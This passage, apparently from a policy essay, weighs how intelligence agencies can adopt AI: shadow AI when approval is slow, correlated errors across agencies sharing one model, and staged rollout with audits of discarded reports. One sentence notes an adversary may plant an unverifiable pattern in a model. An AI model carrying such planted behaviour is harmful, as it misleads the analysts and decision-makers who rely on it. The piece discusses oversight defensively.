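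Strict rules can also lead staff to hide their AI use. The Cipher Brief notes that "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, often indicates that their employer hasn't given them a secure alternative quickly enough. If an agency takes two years to approve a summariser, some analysts will find their own, and the agency will have no logs of its use.

These arguments are persuasive for search assistance, which an agency could introduce quickly alongside ordinary reading, but much weaker for lethal decisions. An adversary may have planted a pattern that nobody can verify. Agencies that use the same model may also all miss the same report, which is less likely with human analysts, even though they miss things too.

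Most of the controls also don't require an agency to delay using AI. The agency can start with limited use, audit what the system discards, compare its results with people's work, and expand its permissions if it does better than they do. DiMolfetta reported that Ratcliffe promised the CIA would "course correct" as it adopts AI. To do that, the CIA would have to find out when the system had wrongly set aside a report or repeated a lie, and then contact the people who had relied on the result.
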